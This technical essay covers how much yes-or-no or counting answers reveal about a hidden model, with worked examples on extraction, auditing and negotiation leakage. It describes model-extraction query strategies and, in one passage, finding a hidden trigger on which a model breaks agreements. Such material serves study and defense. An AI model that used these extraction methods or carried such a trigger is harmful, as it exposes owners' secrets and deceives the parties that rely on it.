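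Capacities are also safer to add. Suppose an asker is 90% sure that a holder runs version A of a program and divides the other 10% equally among versions B, C and D. One verdict separates A and B from C and D, and another separates A and C from B and D. After either verdict alone, the asker's best guess is right 93.3% of the time, a min-entropy leakage of 0.052 bits. After both verdicts, the asker knows the version for certain, a leakage of 0.152 bits, which is about 45% more than the two separate figures combined. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) derives bounds on the total leakage from several answers about the same secret. The cruder rule of counting one full bit per verdict never underestimates the total. Adding separate figures for mutual information is also safe if the asker fixed its questions in advance and each answer depends only on the model.

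### Finding one number by halving

A limit of k bits is most worrying when the secret is short. Suppose the rival knows only that the holder's capitulation threshold lies between zero and a loss of one billion. Suppose also that the holder will truthfully say whether it would give in to a threat of any size the rival names. The rival can then halve the interval with each answer, as it did with the proof requests.

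Seven verdicts narrow the threshold to one part in 128 of the range, an interval of less than 8 million. Twenty verdicts narrow it to one part in 1,048,576, an interval of less than 1,000. By the measures above, those twenty verdicts give the rival at most 20 bits. The procedure doesn't depend on luck or on prior knowledge beyond the range, and each question looks unremarkable on its own.

Köpf and Basin propose describing a system by the uncertainty that remains after n steps of the best possible attack, an approach they developed further in a journal version of the paper. For a threshold with 1,024 equally likely values, the remaining uncertainty falls by one bit per question, from 10 bits to 0. They also measure remaining uncertainty as a number of guesses, since an attacker may have more than one try. With all 1,024 values possible, an attacker that tries them one at a time needs 512.5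 guesses on average, and after five halvings it needs 16.5.

The rival can keep halving the range only if it chooses each threat size after hearing the previous answer. If it had to submit all seven sizes in advance, they would cut the range into only eight intervals. The holder gives in to every threat above its threshold and to none below, so only 8 of the 128 conceivable sequences of answers could occur, and the answers could reveal at most 3 bits instead of 7. The rival would need 127 fixed queries to match seven adaptive ones, and 1,048,575 to match twenty.

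Boreale and Pampaloni show that the gap can be arbitrarily large. In their example, a secret bit sits in one of N envelopes, and every other envelope contains a note giving that envelope's number. Someone who can read each note before choosing the next envelope needs at most two openings, while someone who must list the envelopes beforehand may need N−1. They also prove that if the mechanism always gives the same answer to the same question, a fixed list needs no more questions than the number of different questions that could come up anywhere in the adaptive strategy. For seven rounds of halving, that number is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 64, or 127, so the threshold case reaches this limit exactly.

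Requiring a rival to list its questions in advance would therefore protect the holder only if the holder also restricted the kind of question allowed. The Liège slides include a game called sixty-three, in which six yes-or-no questions, all fixed beforehand, identify any whole number from 0 to 63 by in effect asking for its binary digits. A rival that can ask "is the third binary digit of your threshold a 1?" loses nothing by submitting all its questions at once. *Searching games with errors* (Pelc, 2002), a survey of games in which some answers may be lies, classifies them by the type of question allowed and by how far the players may react to one another.

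Boreale and Pampaloni prove that, with no limit on the number of questions, adaptive and fixed strategies can reveal the same maximum amount, which depends only on which secrets no question can tell apart. In their example of ten hospital records, two pairs of patients each share a postcode, age and discharge date. An attacker who asks about those three attributes can learn at most 2.92 of the 3.32 bits needed to single out one patient. Similarly, no question can tell apart the rescaled copies of a ReLU network.

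### Which bits matter

All these measures count every bit equally, but some bits are more useful to the rival than others. For a threshold that could be any whole number of millions from 0 to 1,023, the questions "is it at least 512 million?" and "is it an odd number of millions?" each reveal exactly one bit, but only the first is useful to an extortionist.

Some measures capture the difference. Boreale and Pampaloni allow any continuous measure of uncertainty for which a mixture of two sets of beliefs is at least as uncertain as the two are on average. Variance qualifies, and its square root, the standard deviation, gives the typical distance between the threshold and its average value. The question about 512 million cuts the standard deviation from about 296 million to about 148 million, while the question about odd numbers leaves it at about 296 million. Boreale and Pampaloni prove that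 each such measure corresponds to the expected loss of some decision-maker, so choosing a measure means making an assumption about the rival's goal.

*Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) makes the choice explicit with a gain function, which gives the adversary's gain from each guess, given the true secret. The function can reward coming close to the secret, getting part of it right, identifying one of its properties, or succeeding within a set number of tries. The "miracle" theorem, recalled in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, connects this approach to the earlier limits. Whatever the gain function, an answer can multiply the adversary's expected gain by no more than the min-entropy capacity allows. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) considers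 the worst case over every function of the secret that an adversary might want to guess, which suits a holder that doesn't know the adversary's goal.

So k verdicts multiply any such gain by at most 2ᵏ. This limit protects a large secret far better than a small one. An asker's chance of guessing billions of weights is so close to zero that it stays negligible after twenty doublings. But a rival that sees even odds that the holder would pay to avert a loss of 11 million needs only one doubling to be certain.

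The holder may also struggle to tell which questions are dangerous. Boreale and Pampaloni prove that, for a system described by a logical formula, it is NP-hard to decide whether any single yes-or-no question leaks anything. This means that no known method solves every case efficiently. In their proof, the system reveals its secret bit only if the question satisfies a formula, so finding a leaky question is as hard as satisfying the formula. The holder can always count its answers, but it may have no practical way to check whether a harmless-looking question has a hidden purpose.

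Few researchers have tried to put bit values on the attributes of an actual machine-learning model. *AIRAVATA* (Duddu and Rao, 2019), an early attempt, gives 0.556 bits for the settings of the training objective, 0.372 for the type of activation function, 0.251 for the number of layers and 0.227 for the parameters themselves. Duddu and Rao listed the 32 possible combinations of five types of attack, marked from the published literature which attributes each combination would reveal, and labelled the resulting knowledge "low", "medium" or "high" according to the number of attributes revealed. The bits measure how well each attribute predicts that label, not leakage from any model. This explains why the parameters score lowest even though they make up nearly all of a network.

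One of their findings does carry over to real negotiations. Adding an attack that times the model's replies to one that infers its architecture from its outputs didn't change the estimate, because timing reveals only the number of layers, which the other attack already supplies. How many bits the asker gains from that number depends on what it already knows. An asker that considers every depth from 1 to 64 layers equally likely gains 6 bits, while one that has already read the depth in the holder's documentation gains none.

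## How many answers would identify a whole model in principle?

Learning theorists study this question as "exact learning". A teacher holds a function from a class that the learner knows, and the learner tries to identify it with as few questions as possible. Here the teacher is the holder, the function is the hidden model, and the class contains every model the holder might have as far as the asker knows. The class may be very large, but it is finite if the model stores its weights with finite precision.

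### The minimum, and who can reach it

Since k verdicts allow at most 2ᵏ different transcripts, an asker with more than 2ᵏ candidates will find that at least two of them produce the same transcript, and it can't tell those two apart. To be sure of identifying one model among N, it therefore needs

k ≥ log₂ N

verdicts. Bshouty (2017), in *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries*, gives this bound along with a version for askers that choose questions at random and accept some risk of error. An asker that wants to be right at least three times in four still needs log₂ N − 1 verdicts, so accepting that risk saves it only one question.

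An asker that can pose any yes-or-no question can identify the model in the minimum number of questions by numbering the candidates and halving the list with each answer, as the rival did with the capitulation threshold. Identifying one model among a million candidates takes 20 questions.

A model with a trillion parameters stored at 4 bits each has 2 to the power of 4 trillion possible sets of weights, since each parameter can take 16 values. Finding the exact weights therefore requires at least 4 trillion yes-or-no answers. Collecting them would take about 127,000 years at one answer a second, or about 46 days at a million a second. Fewer answers are needed if each has more possible values. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry up to 16.6 bits, which lowers the minimum to about 240 billion answers.

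The asker doesn't need to list the candidate models. It can ask for the weights one bit at a time ("is the third bit of weight 5,000 a 1?"). No sensible holder would answer such questions, and the number of answers needed changes greatly when the holder restricts what can be asked.

### Password models

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) gives the standard example of a class of models that is easy to identify when any yes/no question is allowed and very hard when questions are restricted. Each candidate outputs yes for exactly one string of n binary digits, its password, and no for every other string. There are 2ⁿ candidates, so n answers are the minimum, and they are enough if the asker can ask any yes/no question. But an asker who can only submit strings and see the model's output may need 2ⁿ − 1 queries. For a 20-bit password, that is 1,048,575 queries instead of 20.

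The proof replaces the holder with an adversary that has not yet chosen a password. The adversary answers no to every query and crosses the queried string off its list. While at least two strings remain, either could be the password, so the asker can't be certain. Each query removes only one string, so the asker has to query all but one. A real holder whose password happened to be the last string left would give the same answers, so no strategy can guarantee success with fewer queries.

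Angluin studied six types of question. A *membership query* asks for the model's answer on one input, which is ordinary input-output access for a model that says yes or no. An *equivalence query* proposes a complete model and asks whether the hidden one is identical. If it isn't, the reply includes a counterexample, an input on which the two differ. The other four ask how the set of inputs that get a yes relates to another set, for example whether the two are disjoint, and also return an example when the answer is no.

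Most of these extra query types don't help against passwords if every question has to name one of the candidate models. Even with membership, equivalence, subset and disjointness queries together, the asker may need 2ⁿ − 1 questions. The exception is a superset query, in which the asker names one string and asks whether the model accepts any other. If it does, the reply includes that other string, which is the password.

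### Questions about many inputs at once

The password stays safe because each question must name a candidate. Bshouty begins with a Second World War case where dropping a similar restriction saved a great deal of work. The US Public Health Service wanted to find recruits with syphilis, but testing every soldier separately was expensive. In 1943, Robert Dorfman pointed out that a laboratory could mix many blood samples and test the mixture, which comes out positive if anyone in the group is infected.

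Suppose exactly ten soldiers out of 100,000 are infected. Testing them one at a time may take 99,999 tests. With pooled tests, the laboratory can repeatedly halve the group until it finds one infected soldier, which takes at most 17 tests, and then repeat the process on the rest. That finds all ten in at most 170 tests. The counting bound for this problem is 145 tests, so any other method could save at most 25 tests in the worst case.

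Many verification questions have the same form as a pooled test. "Does your model ever break a promise in situations of this kind?" covers a whole set of inputs, and the answer is yes if any of them triggers the behaviour. A rival that can choose the sets freely can use such questions to search for the triggering input. The options compare as follows for a 20-bit password.

| What the asker may ask | Answers needed at worst |
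|---|---|
| "Does the model say yes to this input?" | 1,048,575 |
| "Does the model say yes to any input in this set?", for any set | 20 |
| "Is the model identical to this one? If not, show an input where they differ", for any proposed model | 1 |

In the last row, the asker proposes a model that always outputs no, and the only possible counterexample is the password. This doesn't contradict the counting bound, because a reply that contains a 20-bit string can carry 20 bits.

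Angluin generalises the last row. If the asker may propose any model, including ones that aren't candidates, it can propose the majority vote of the remaining candidates. A counterexample is an input on which the majority was wrong, so it rules out at least half of them, and about log₂ N proposals are enough. If every proposal must be a candidate, this advantage can disappear completely. Participants in a 1987 seminar at Santa Cruz built a class of N candidates, the "double sunflower", that takes N − 1 questions even when all six types of question are allowed.

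Counterexamples can help a great deal with more realistic models too. Consider a rule that has several lists of conditions and says yes when every condition on at least one list holds. An agent's rule for retaliating might look like this: "the rival broke a promise and profited from it, or it attacked an ally". Angluin's method builds a copy one list at a time:

1. The asker proposes its current copy, which at first always says no. The reply is a situation in which the hidden rule says yes and the copy says no.
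2. The asker removes conditions from that situation one at a time, checking with an ordinary query whether the rule still says yes. The conditions it can't remove form one of the hidden lists.
3. The asker adds that list to the copy and proposes it again.

With 40 possible conditions and 21 lists, identifying the rule takes at most 22 proposals and 840 ordinary queries. Angluin proves that if a failed proposal gets only a "no", without a counterexample, some rules of the same size take at least 1,048,575 questions.

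If the holder refuses to supply counterexamples, the asker can look for them by trying random inputs on both the hidden model and its copy. If the copy is wrong on at least 1% of inputs, 459 random tests will expose it with at least 99% probability. Random testing fails on passwords, because a copy that is wrong on one or two inputs in a million will pass almost every test.

The number of answers needed can depend on how the holder measures distance between inputs. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, report a result by Otto and colleagues about linear classifiers, which split the space of inputs with a flat boundary. The asker submits an input and receives a counterfactual explanation, which is the closest input that gets a different answer. With ordinary straight-line distance, one such reply reveals every parameter of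 the classifier, because the shortest path to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle. The path's direction gives the weights, and its endpoint shows where the boundary lies. If the holder measures distance by adding up the changes to each feature, the asker needs p + 1 replies, where p is the number of features.

### Why some classes resist

In learning theory, the teaching dimension is the number of well-chosen examples a helpful teacher needs, in the hardest case, to rule out every candidate except the true one. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) traces the measure to Goldman and Kearns. For password models it is 1, since the teacher can show the password. Passwords are hard to find because an asker has no teacher and must search for the revealing input.

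The extended teaching dimension accounts for this. It is the number of inputs needed to leave at most one candidate, whatever pattern of answers the asker faces, including patterns that no candidate would produce in full. The worst pattern for passwords is "no" every time, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 inputs. Bshouty presents bounds proved by Moshkov, in which E stands for the extended teaching dimension and N for the number of candidates. The number of membership queries an asker needs is at least the larger of E and log₂ N, and at most

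(E / log₂ E) × log₂ N + E

For a 20-bit password, these bounds give a minimum of 1,048,575 answers and a maximum of about 2.1 million, so E accounts for nearly all the answers needed.

Hayashi, Matsumoto and colleagues extend the idea to every combination of Angluin's question types. They show that an asker can learn a class with a modest number of questions exactly when a "good" question exists for every subset of candidates that might remain. Free questions always include a good one, because the asker can split any list in half. Input-output queries on password models include no good question until very few candidates are left. A cap on the number of questions is therefore a poor guide to how much of a model is safe unless the holder also fixes which questions it will answer.

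An asker limited to input-output queries can choose the input that splits the remaining candidates most evenly. Bshouty shows that, with N candidates, this takes at most ln N times as many queries as the best possible strategy, where ln N is about 14 for a million candidates. But choosing inputs this way takes more computation as the number of candidates grows, and nobody can list the candidates for a large neural network. Query counts in learning theory usually assume unlimited computing power, so they can understate how many queries a real asker would need.

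### Searching without a map

An attack's query count is easier to interpret next to the minimum any attacker would need. In *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) treat model extraction as an online search, in which the attacker learns about the model only by querying it. They compare this attacker with one that already knows the target model and needs only enough queries to prove that it is right. An attack is c-competitive if, for every possible target, it uses at most c times as many queries as the all-knowing attacker.

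For password models, the all-knowing attacker needs only one query, because it can submit the password and get a yes. An ordinary attacker may need 2ⁿ − 1 queries, so no attack restricted to input-output queries can guarantee a ratio below 2ⁿ − 1 between its query count and the all-knowing attacker's.

Khouna and colleagues apply the measure to decision trees, which classify an input by comparing its features with a series of thresholds. Their attack asks for counterfactual explanations. Each query returns the closest input that gets a different answer, which reveals much more than the answer alone. The attack starts at the centre of the input space, and the input it gets back shows where one of the thresholds lies. The attack cuts the space in two there and repeats the process in each part until all inputs within a part get the same answer. The attacker then has a copy of the tree and knows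 that it matches the original on every input.

If a tree has n thresholds, the all-knowing attacker needs at least 2n + 1 queries, one for each threshold and one for each of the n + 1 regions they create. With m features, the ratio for the real attack is at most

(2(1 + n/m)ᵐ − 1) / (2n + 1)

With twenty thresholds spread over two features, the ratio is about 5.9. With the same twenty spread over ten features, it is about 2,880 (118,097 queries against 41). Khouna and colleagues prove that no attack that divides up the space in this way can improve on their worst case.

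On forests, which combine the votes of many trees, the attack needed far fewer queries than its worst case. Khouna and colleagues trained their forests on COMPAS, a criminal-justice dataset, using five input features. A forest of 5 trees with about 490 nodes took 74 queries on average, and one of 100 trees with about 6,900 nodes took 130. The number of queries grew roughly as the number of nodes to the power 0.38. Large forests are redundant, so a much smaller tree can reproduce their behaviour exactly. Two earlier attacks, which train a copy on counterfactual explanations, were given 3,000 queries each and agreed with the forests on 98% to 100% of test inputs, but they couldn't certify that the copies matched on every possible input.

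These forests had only five features, and the ratio can grow quickly as features are added, so we can't extrapolate from their low counts to models with thousands of inputs.

### What shrinks the count

The figure of 4 trillion verdicts counts every setting of the weights as a different model. Many settings are only reordered or rescaled versions of one another and behave identically, but accounting for these symmetries reduces the figure very little. Suppose the trillion-parameter model has 100 layers of 100,000 units each. Ignoring the order of the units removes about 1.5 million bits per layer, or 152 million in total. Ignoring rescaling removes at most 4 bits per unit, or another 40 million. Together they remove about 0.005% of the 4 trillion. A network might contain other redundancy, as the forests did.

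An asker that accepts a near match can need even fewer questions. It only has to choose from a catalogue that contains a close enough match for every candidate, and if it can ask any yes/no question, the number it needs is log₂ of the catalogue's length. If rounding each weight from 4 bits to 2 leaves the behaviour close enough, the count falls to 2 trillion. Other kinds of question can also work well. *Robust Interactive Learning* (2011) studies queries that name an answer and a set of inputs and ask the holder to point to one input in the set that gets that answer, if there is one. If the hidden model belongs to a known class and the answers contain no errors, a strategy based on halving finds a nearly correct copy with far fewer of these queries than the number of random examples a learner would need. However, Kulkarni, Mitter and Tsitsiklis (1993), in *Active Learning Using Arbitrary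 Binary Valued Queries*, prove that even an asker that can ask any yes/no question can approximately learn only the classes that are learnable from random examples.

Tolerating a small fraction of errors makes the problem trivial for password models, but the result is useless. Any two of these models differ on only two inputs, so with a 20-bit password, a model guessed at random without any queries is right on at least 99.9998% of inputs but almost certainly has the wrong password.

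Prior knowledge usually saves the most answers. Suppose the asker knows that the trillion-parameter model is a public model plus a small update. Developers often adapt large models with low-rank updates, which express the change to a large table of weights as the product of two thin tables. If the update changes one table of 10,000 by 10,000 weights in each of 100 layers, and the thin tables are 10 entries wide, each layer needs 200,000 new numbers instead of 100 million. The whole update has 20 million numbers, or 80 million bits at 4 bits each. An asker free to ask any question would need 80 million verdicts, 50,000 times fewer than for a model it knows nothing about.

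Smaller changes take even fewer verdicts to identify. If the holder altered only 1,000 of the trillion weights, each alteration takes about 40 bits to locate and 4 to describe, so about 44,000 verdicts are enough. If the hidden model is one of 1,000 public variants, 10 verdicts are enough to identify it.

Goldsmith, Sloan and colleagues study the same effect with more restricted questions. Their "revision algorithms" start from a known rule and use membership and equivalence queries to find the changes that turn it into the hidden rule. The number of queries needed depends mainly on the number of changes and grows very slowly with the number of variables the rule could involve.

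The savings from prior knowledge also depend on which questions the holder allows. Suppose the hidden model matches a public one on every input except a secret 40-bit trigger, on which it breaks its agreements. An asker that knows this, and can ask whether any chosen set of inputs contains the trigger, finds it in 40 yes-or-no answers. An asker that can only submit inputs one at a time may need 2⁴⁰ − 1 queries, about 1.1 trillion, even though it knew almost the entire model from the start.

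## Can a property be checked without learning the rest of the model?

An asker checking one property of a hidden model may not need the log₂ N answers that would identify the model among N candidates. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron gave this problem its general form in *Property Testing and Its Connection to Learning and Approximation* (1998). A property tester has to tell functions that have some property from functions that are "ε-far" from it, meaning that they differ from every function with the property on at least a share ε of inputs. The tester may give either answer for functions in between.

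Many of their results concern networks of points and lines. For example, a tester might check whether every point can be given one of two colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The tester picks some points at random, asks which pairs are joined, and tries to colour just those points. A two-colourable network always passes, because any part of it is also two-colourable, and a network that is far from two-colourable will probably fail. Goldreich and colleagues show that the number of queries depends on ε and not on the size of the network. If 100 points are enough, the tester needs 4,950 answers, even when a full description of the network would take 500 billion.

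The effect on leakage is easier to see with a model that reads a million-bit string and outputs whether the number of 1s at a secret set of positions is odd. Identifying the set takes at least a million yes-or-no answers. A test devised by Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld checks only whether the model is of this kind, using three queries per round. The asker submits two random strings, then a third string that has a 1 wherever exactly one of the first two does. If the model is of this kind, the first two outputs determine the third. If it differs from every model of this kind on at least 10% of inputs, each round detects this with a probability of at least 10%, so 44 rounds (132 queries) detect it at least 99% of the time. When the model passes, the third answer in each round was predictable from the first two, so the asker has learned at most 88 bits of the million-bit secret.

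Property testing can use fewer queries only because it ignores rare exceptions. A model that satisfies a property on every input except one secret trigger is almost identical to a model that always satisfies it, so a property tester doesn't have to tell them apart. Property testing can support the claim that a model rarely violates the property, but showing that it never does requires searching for the trigger, which is like guessing a password.

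### When testing costs as much as learning

Testing from random examples never takes many more examples than learning, because the tester can learn a close copy first and then check whether the copy fits. *Testing Properties of Edge Distributions* (2026) restates this result from the 1998 paper. It also restates that the number of examples needed for learning is proportional to the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs on which the candidates can produce every possible pattern of answers. This proportionality holds even when the learner chooses its own queries.

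The VC dimension sets no such minimum for testing. *VC Dimension and Distribution-Free Sample-Based Testing* (2020) asks which classes take fewer samples to test than to learn. According to *Testing Properties of Edge Distributions*, both of the 2020 paper's examples of such classes seem to rely on the birthday paradox, the fact that a fairly small random group is likely to contain a repeat. Suppose there are 10,000 equally common types of customer, and the property is that a lender's model treats customers of the same type alike. To learn such a model to within 10% error, an asker must see how it treats about 8,000 types. To test the property, the asker can take 1,000 random customers, who will include about 50 pairs of the same type, and look for a pair that the model treated differently. If the model is 10%-far from the property, the asker will find such a pair about 99% of the time.

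The tester still sees 1,000 answers. If the lender passes, the tester learns how its model treats about 950 of the 10,000 types.

Testing for a property sometimes takes about as many queries as learning the function. A "dictator" function copies one of its n input bits and ignores the rest. *Active Property Testing* (2011) studies testers that choose their queries from a pool of random inputs. It proves that they need on the order of log n queries to tell a dictator from a random function, about as many as it takes to learn which bit a dictator copies. With a million input bits, ten answers can form only 1,024 patterns, so about 1,000 of the bits will match any given pattern by chance. A random function therefore looks like a dictator until the tester has made enough queries to learn which bit a dictator would be copying. If the tester can make up its own inputs, the number of queries it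 needs doesn't grow with n. As with passwords, the number depends on which questions the holder allows.

The asker could also get help from the holder. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) describes work by Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff on interactive proofs, in which an untrusted prover tries to convince a verifier that a model is nearly as accurate as the best in its class. For some classes, the verifier needs less data than it would need to learn a good model itself, but for others it needs just as much.

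### Auditing a lender

Fairness auditing illustrates these results well, because auditors want one number about a model that its owner wants to keep secret. Yan and Zhang consider a regulator examining a company's yes-or-no classifier, such as a lender's. The regulator wants to estimate demographic parity, the difference between the rates at which the classifier outputs yes for two groups. It knows what family of models the classifier comes from and can submit any input.

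A regulator can use random sampling to estimate the difference in approval rates between two groups without any knowledge of the model. The regulator queries the model on random members of each group and subtracts one approval rate from the other. However complicated the model is, about 1,540 queries are enough to get within 5 percentage points 95% of the time, and about 38,000 are enough to get within 1 point.

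But Yan and Zhang point out that the company could change its model after the audit. If the new model gives the same answers to the regulator's questions, the regulator has no evidence of a change, even though the disparity may be quite different. They therefore define a stricter goal, a "manipulation-proof" estimate, which must be accurate for every model in the family that fits the answers.

Their example shows how many queries this can take. One group has a single possible applicant, whom every model refuses. The other has n equally likely applicants, and the model may treat them in any way. A handful of random queries gives the disparity to within 25 points with 90% probability. But if the model refuses everyone and the regulator has asked about half of the n applicants, the company could still switch to a model that approves all the others, which would raise the disparity from 0 to 50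 points. With a million applicants, a regulator that wants a manipulation-proof estimate has to query the model on roughly half a million of them. A random sample is enough again if the company follows the commit-then-prove pattern, because it can't swap its model.

For regulators without such a commitment, Yan and Zhang describe the deterministic strategy with the fewest queries in the worst case. The regulator keeps a list V of the models that fit the answers so far and chooses the next question by calculating the cost of every possible continuation:

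Cost(V) = 0 if the disparities of the models in V differ by at most 2ε

Cost(V) = 1 + minₓ max_y Cost(V after the model answers y to question x) otherwise

Exact learning follows the same rule, except that it stops only when one model is left. The audit can stop while thousands of models remain, provided they have similar disparities, so the company keeps some of its secret. How much it keeps depends on the family of models. Yan and Zhang show that even approximating the minimum number of questions an audit needs is intractable under standard assumptions, so they propose a practical algorithm that asks somewhat more.

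Sometimes the audit that needs the fewest queries is one that copies the model. For linear classifiers with d input features and normally distributed populations, Yan and Zhang prove that an audit with accuracy ε needs on the order of min(d, 1/ε²) queries, apart from logarithmic factors. When 1/ε² is smaller than d, random sampling is about as good as any other method. When d is smaller, the best method is to use binary searches to find where the classifier's boundary crosses each axis. For 20 features and an accuracy of 1 point, that takes around 1,200 queries instead of 38,000. But the crossing points determine the boundary, so a regulator that wanted to measure one number learns nearly the whole classifier.

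Larger models behave differently. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models that score text rank toxic comments above harmless ones equally well for different groups. The method trains two small stand-in models that both fit the answers so far, one with the largest possible gap between groups and the other with the smallest. It then queries the audited model on the texts where the two disagree most, until their gaps are close together. On a set of about 50,000 online comments, this took an average of 144 queries to get within 0.02 of the true gap, while ordinary stratified sampling took 5,956. The baseline varied a lot, with a 95% interval from 1,268 to 7,652, so the size of the reduction is uncertain. On GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model used to guess people's professions from biographies, the figures were 340 and 1,748.

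Hartmann and colleagues also found that a stand-in imitated the audited model reliably only after about 500 to 750 queries. The comment audit ended well before then, which suggests that an auditor can measure a gap before it has a good copy. But they studied imitation only because it affects how an auditor should choose questions, and they didn't measure what the auditor learned. Each answer was also a numerical score, which can carry much more than one bit.

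### Asking only for comparisons

If the problem is that the auditor sees individual decisions, the holder could stop showing them. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes a "cross-group query", in which the auditor submits one person from each group and receives only the differences between the model's decisions. With two groups and a model that outputs 1 for yes and 0 for no, the answer is 1, 0 or −1. The average answer over random pairs equals the disparity between the groups, regardless of how the auditor pairs people up.

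An answer of 1 or −1 reveals both decisions, because only one pair of decisions can produce each value, while an answer of 0 shows only that the model made the same decision for both people. If the model approves half of each group and the pairs are random, an answer reveals 1.5 bits on average, compared with 2 bits for the two decisions.

The protection gets weaker as the number of groups grows. Ajarra and Basu calculate that with k groups the answer can take 2ᵏ − 1 values, because only approving everyone and refusing everyone produce the same answer. With four groups, there are 15 possible answers instead of 16, which reveal at most 3.91 bits instead of 4. If any two people in the query receive different decisions, the auditor learns all four decisions.

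The auditor, ALeBi, learns the function that maps each combination of people to its comparison. It keeps every candidate function that fits the answers so far, draws combinations at random, and asks about a combination only if the remaining candidates predict different answers. This reduces the number of queries, but it doesn't reduce the leakage by the same amount, because a question with a predictable answer would have leaked nothing.

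The number of queries the auditor needs depends mainly on what Ajarra and Basu call the inter-group star number, s. This is the size of the largest set of queries for which the class contains a reference candidate and, for each query in the set, another candidate that differs from the reference on that query but on no other in the set. For password models, with a reference that always outputs no, s is the number of possible passwords. If s is large enough, each of these candidates differs from the reference on so few inputs that the difference falls within the auditor's error allowance ε.

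The bounds also use the Daniely–Shwartz dimension, DS, which plays the role of the VC dimension when answers can take more than two values. It is never larger than s. (The paper prints that inequality the wrong way round, but its proof gives this direction.) For a fixed small chance of failure, and leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, the number of cross-group queries needed is

- at least max(DS, min(s, 1/ε))
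- at most min(s, DS/ε)

With s = 20, DS = 5 and an error allowance of 1%, both bounds are 20. If s is infinite, the lower bound is 100 and the upper bound is 500, which is the number of random questions the auditor would need.

These bounds apply to learning the whole comparison function. An auditor that wants only the size of the disparity can still use random sampling, which doesn't depend on s. ALeBi's auditor makes more queries and gets a report on where the disparities lie. For instance, on COMPAS, a dataset about predicting reoffending, Ajarra and Basu found larger disparities among non-Caucasian people with several previous arrests. Such a report is more useful to a regulator than a single figure, but it also reveals more about the model.

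Ajarra and Basu argue that comparisons can be fundamentally easier to learn than the model, but their example doesn't establish this. It uses classifiers that split a plane with a straight line through its centre, and pairs each person with a second person a quarter-turn away. They show that the comparisons have a star number of 3 and say that the classifiers have an infinite one. The classifiers' star number is 2. As a line through the centre rotates, the points change sides one at a time, so only the first to cross and the last to cross back can ever be on the wrong side alone. The star number would be infinite if the lines could lie anywhere, because such a line can cut off any single point on a circle.

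Ajarra and Basu warn in their appendix that an auditor who may pair any two people can choose two at exactly opposite positions in the plane. A line through the centre always gives them opposite decisions, so comparing them reveals both decisions. Comparisons therefore protect the model only if the holder also controls which pairs the auditor can ask about. Ajarra and Basu suggest letting the owner prepare the pool of inputs.

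### A hardness result and its limits

Ajarra and Basu also prove that extracting a model through comparisons is hard in one sense. Given a list of candidate models and a list of permitted cross-group queries, it is NP-complete (NP-hard, but with solutions that are easy to check) to decide whether the answers to some set of at most B queries would tell every pair of candidates apart. The proof translates a known hard problem into this one. The known problem resembles choosing the smallest set of medical tests that can distinguish every pair of diseases on a list.

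The result concerns the work of choosing an efficient set of questions in the worst case, so it doesn't show that comparisons keep a model secret. An attacker doesn't need the most efficient set. It can ask every permitted question, or use the even-splitting strategy that Bshouty analysed, which comes within a factor of ln N of the best. Choosing the smallest set of direct questions is just as hard, so hiding the individual decisions doesn't create the difficulty. In the proof, every candidate model outputs yes for the first person in each pair, so a comparison reveals exactly what a direct question about the second person would.

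Most importantly, the theorem puts no limit on leakage. Even without choosing questions well, an attacker may learn enough from the answers to reduce a million candidates to ten.

The experiments are more informative about leakage, but they don't settle the question. Ajarra and Basu trained linear models, random forests and small neural networks on three standard datasets and repeated each audit ten times. After 1,000 queries, ALeBi's estimates of the disparity were generally much closer than those of two baselines, random sampling and an audit that reconstructs the model first, except when reconstruction found the exact model on its list of candidates, which brought its error to essentially zero. On COMPAS, ALeBi's error was about 0.00002, while the error of Yan and Zhang's method was about 0.00005.

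The researchers report that, with small budgets, ALeBi's estimate could be accurate while many models still fitted the answers. A model holder would want this outcome, since the auditor gets its estimate but can't tell which model produced it. They define leakage in bits, by how far the answers shrink the list of candidate models, but their main plot counts the individual decisions revealed to the auditor. That count makes comparisons seem to leak less, because an answer of 0 reveals no individual decision but still rules out every model that would have treated the two people differently.

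### Adding up the counts

A model's holder can reveal less than a comparison would by releasing only totals, such as the number of test questions the model got right. One total from a large test leaks very little, but several totals from overlapping sets of questions can leak everything.

Suppose a model has four hidden results, each right or wrong, and a user can ask how many of any chosen items are right. The user asks about items {1, 2, 4}, then {1, 3, 4}, then {2, 3, 4}, and gets 2, 3 and 2. Items 1, 2 and 3 each appear in two of the sets and item 4 appears in all three, so the sum of the counts is odd only when item 4 is right. The sum here is 7, so item 4 is right. Subtracting it from each count leaves 1 for items 1 and 2, 2 for items 1 and 3, and 1 for items 2 and 3. Items 1 and 3 are therefore both right, and item 2 is wrong. The same three questions reveal all four results for any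 of the 16 possible sets of results.

Using three counts instead of four verdicts saves little, but the saving grows with the number of results. Mathematicians have studied this since the 1960s as the coin-weighing problem, in which the aim is to find the counterfeits among n coins using a scale that shows how many counterfeits are in any chosen pile. For large n, about 2n/log₂ n weighings are enough, and no list of weighings fixed in advance can do much better. Bernt Lindström's construction needs three weighings for four coins and 255 for 1,024.

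Even if the holder reports only the total number of correct answers in each set of questions, 255 well-chosen totals would reveal which of 1,024 answers are correct. If the model answers only yes or no and the asker knows the correct answers, the asker can then work out the model's answer to every question.

Rounding the totals, or adding small errors to them, doesn't necessarily protect the hidden data. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved this in 2003 for a database of n hidden bits that answers questions of the form "how many 1s are there in this subset?" Suppose every answer is within E of the truth. Someone who asks about every subset can then search for a list of n bits that fits all the answers to within E. The true list fits, so the search always succeeds, and any list it finds is wrong in at most 4E places.

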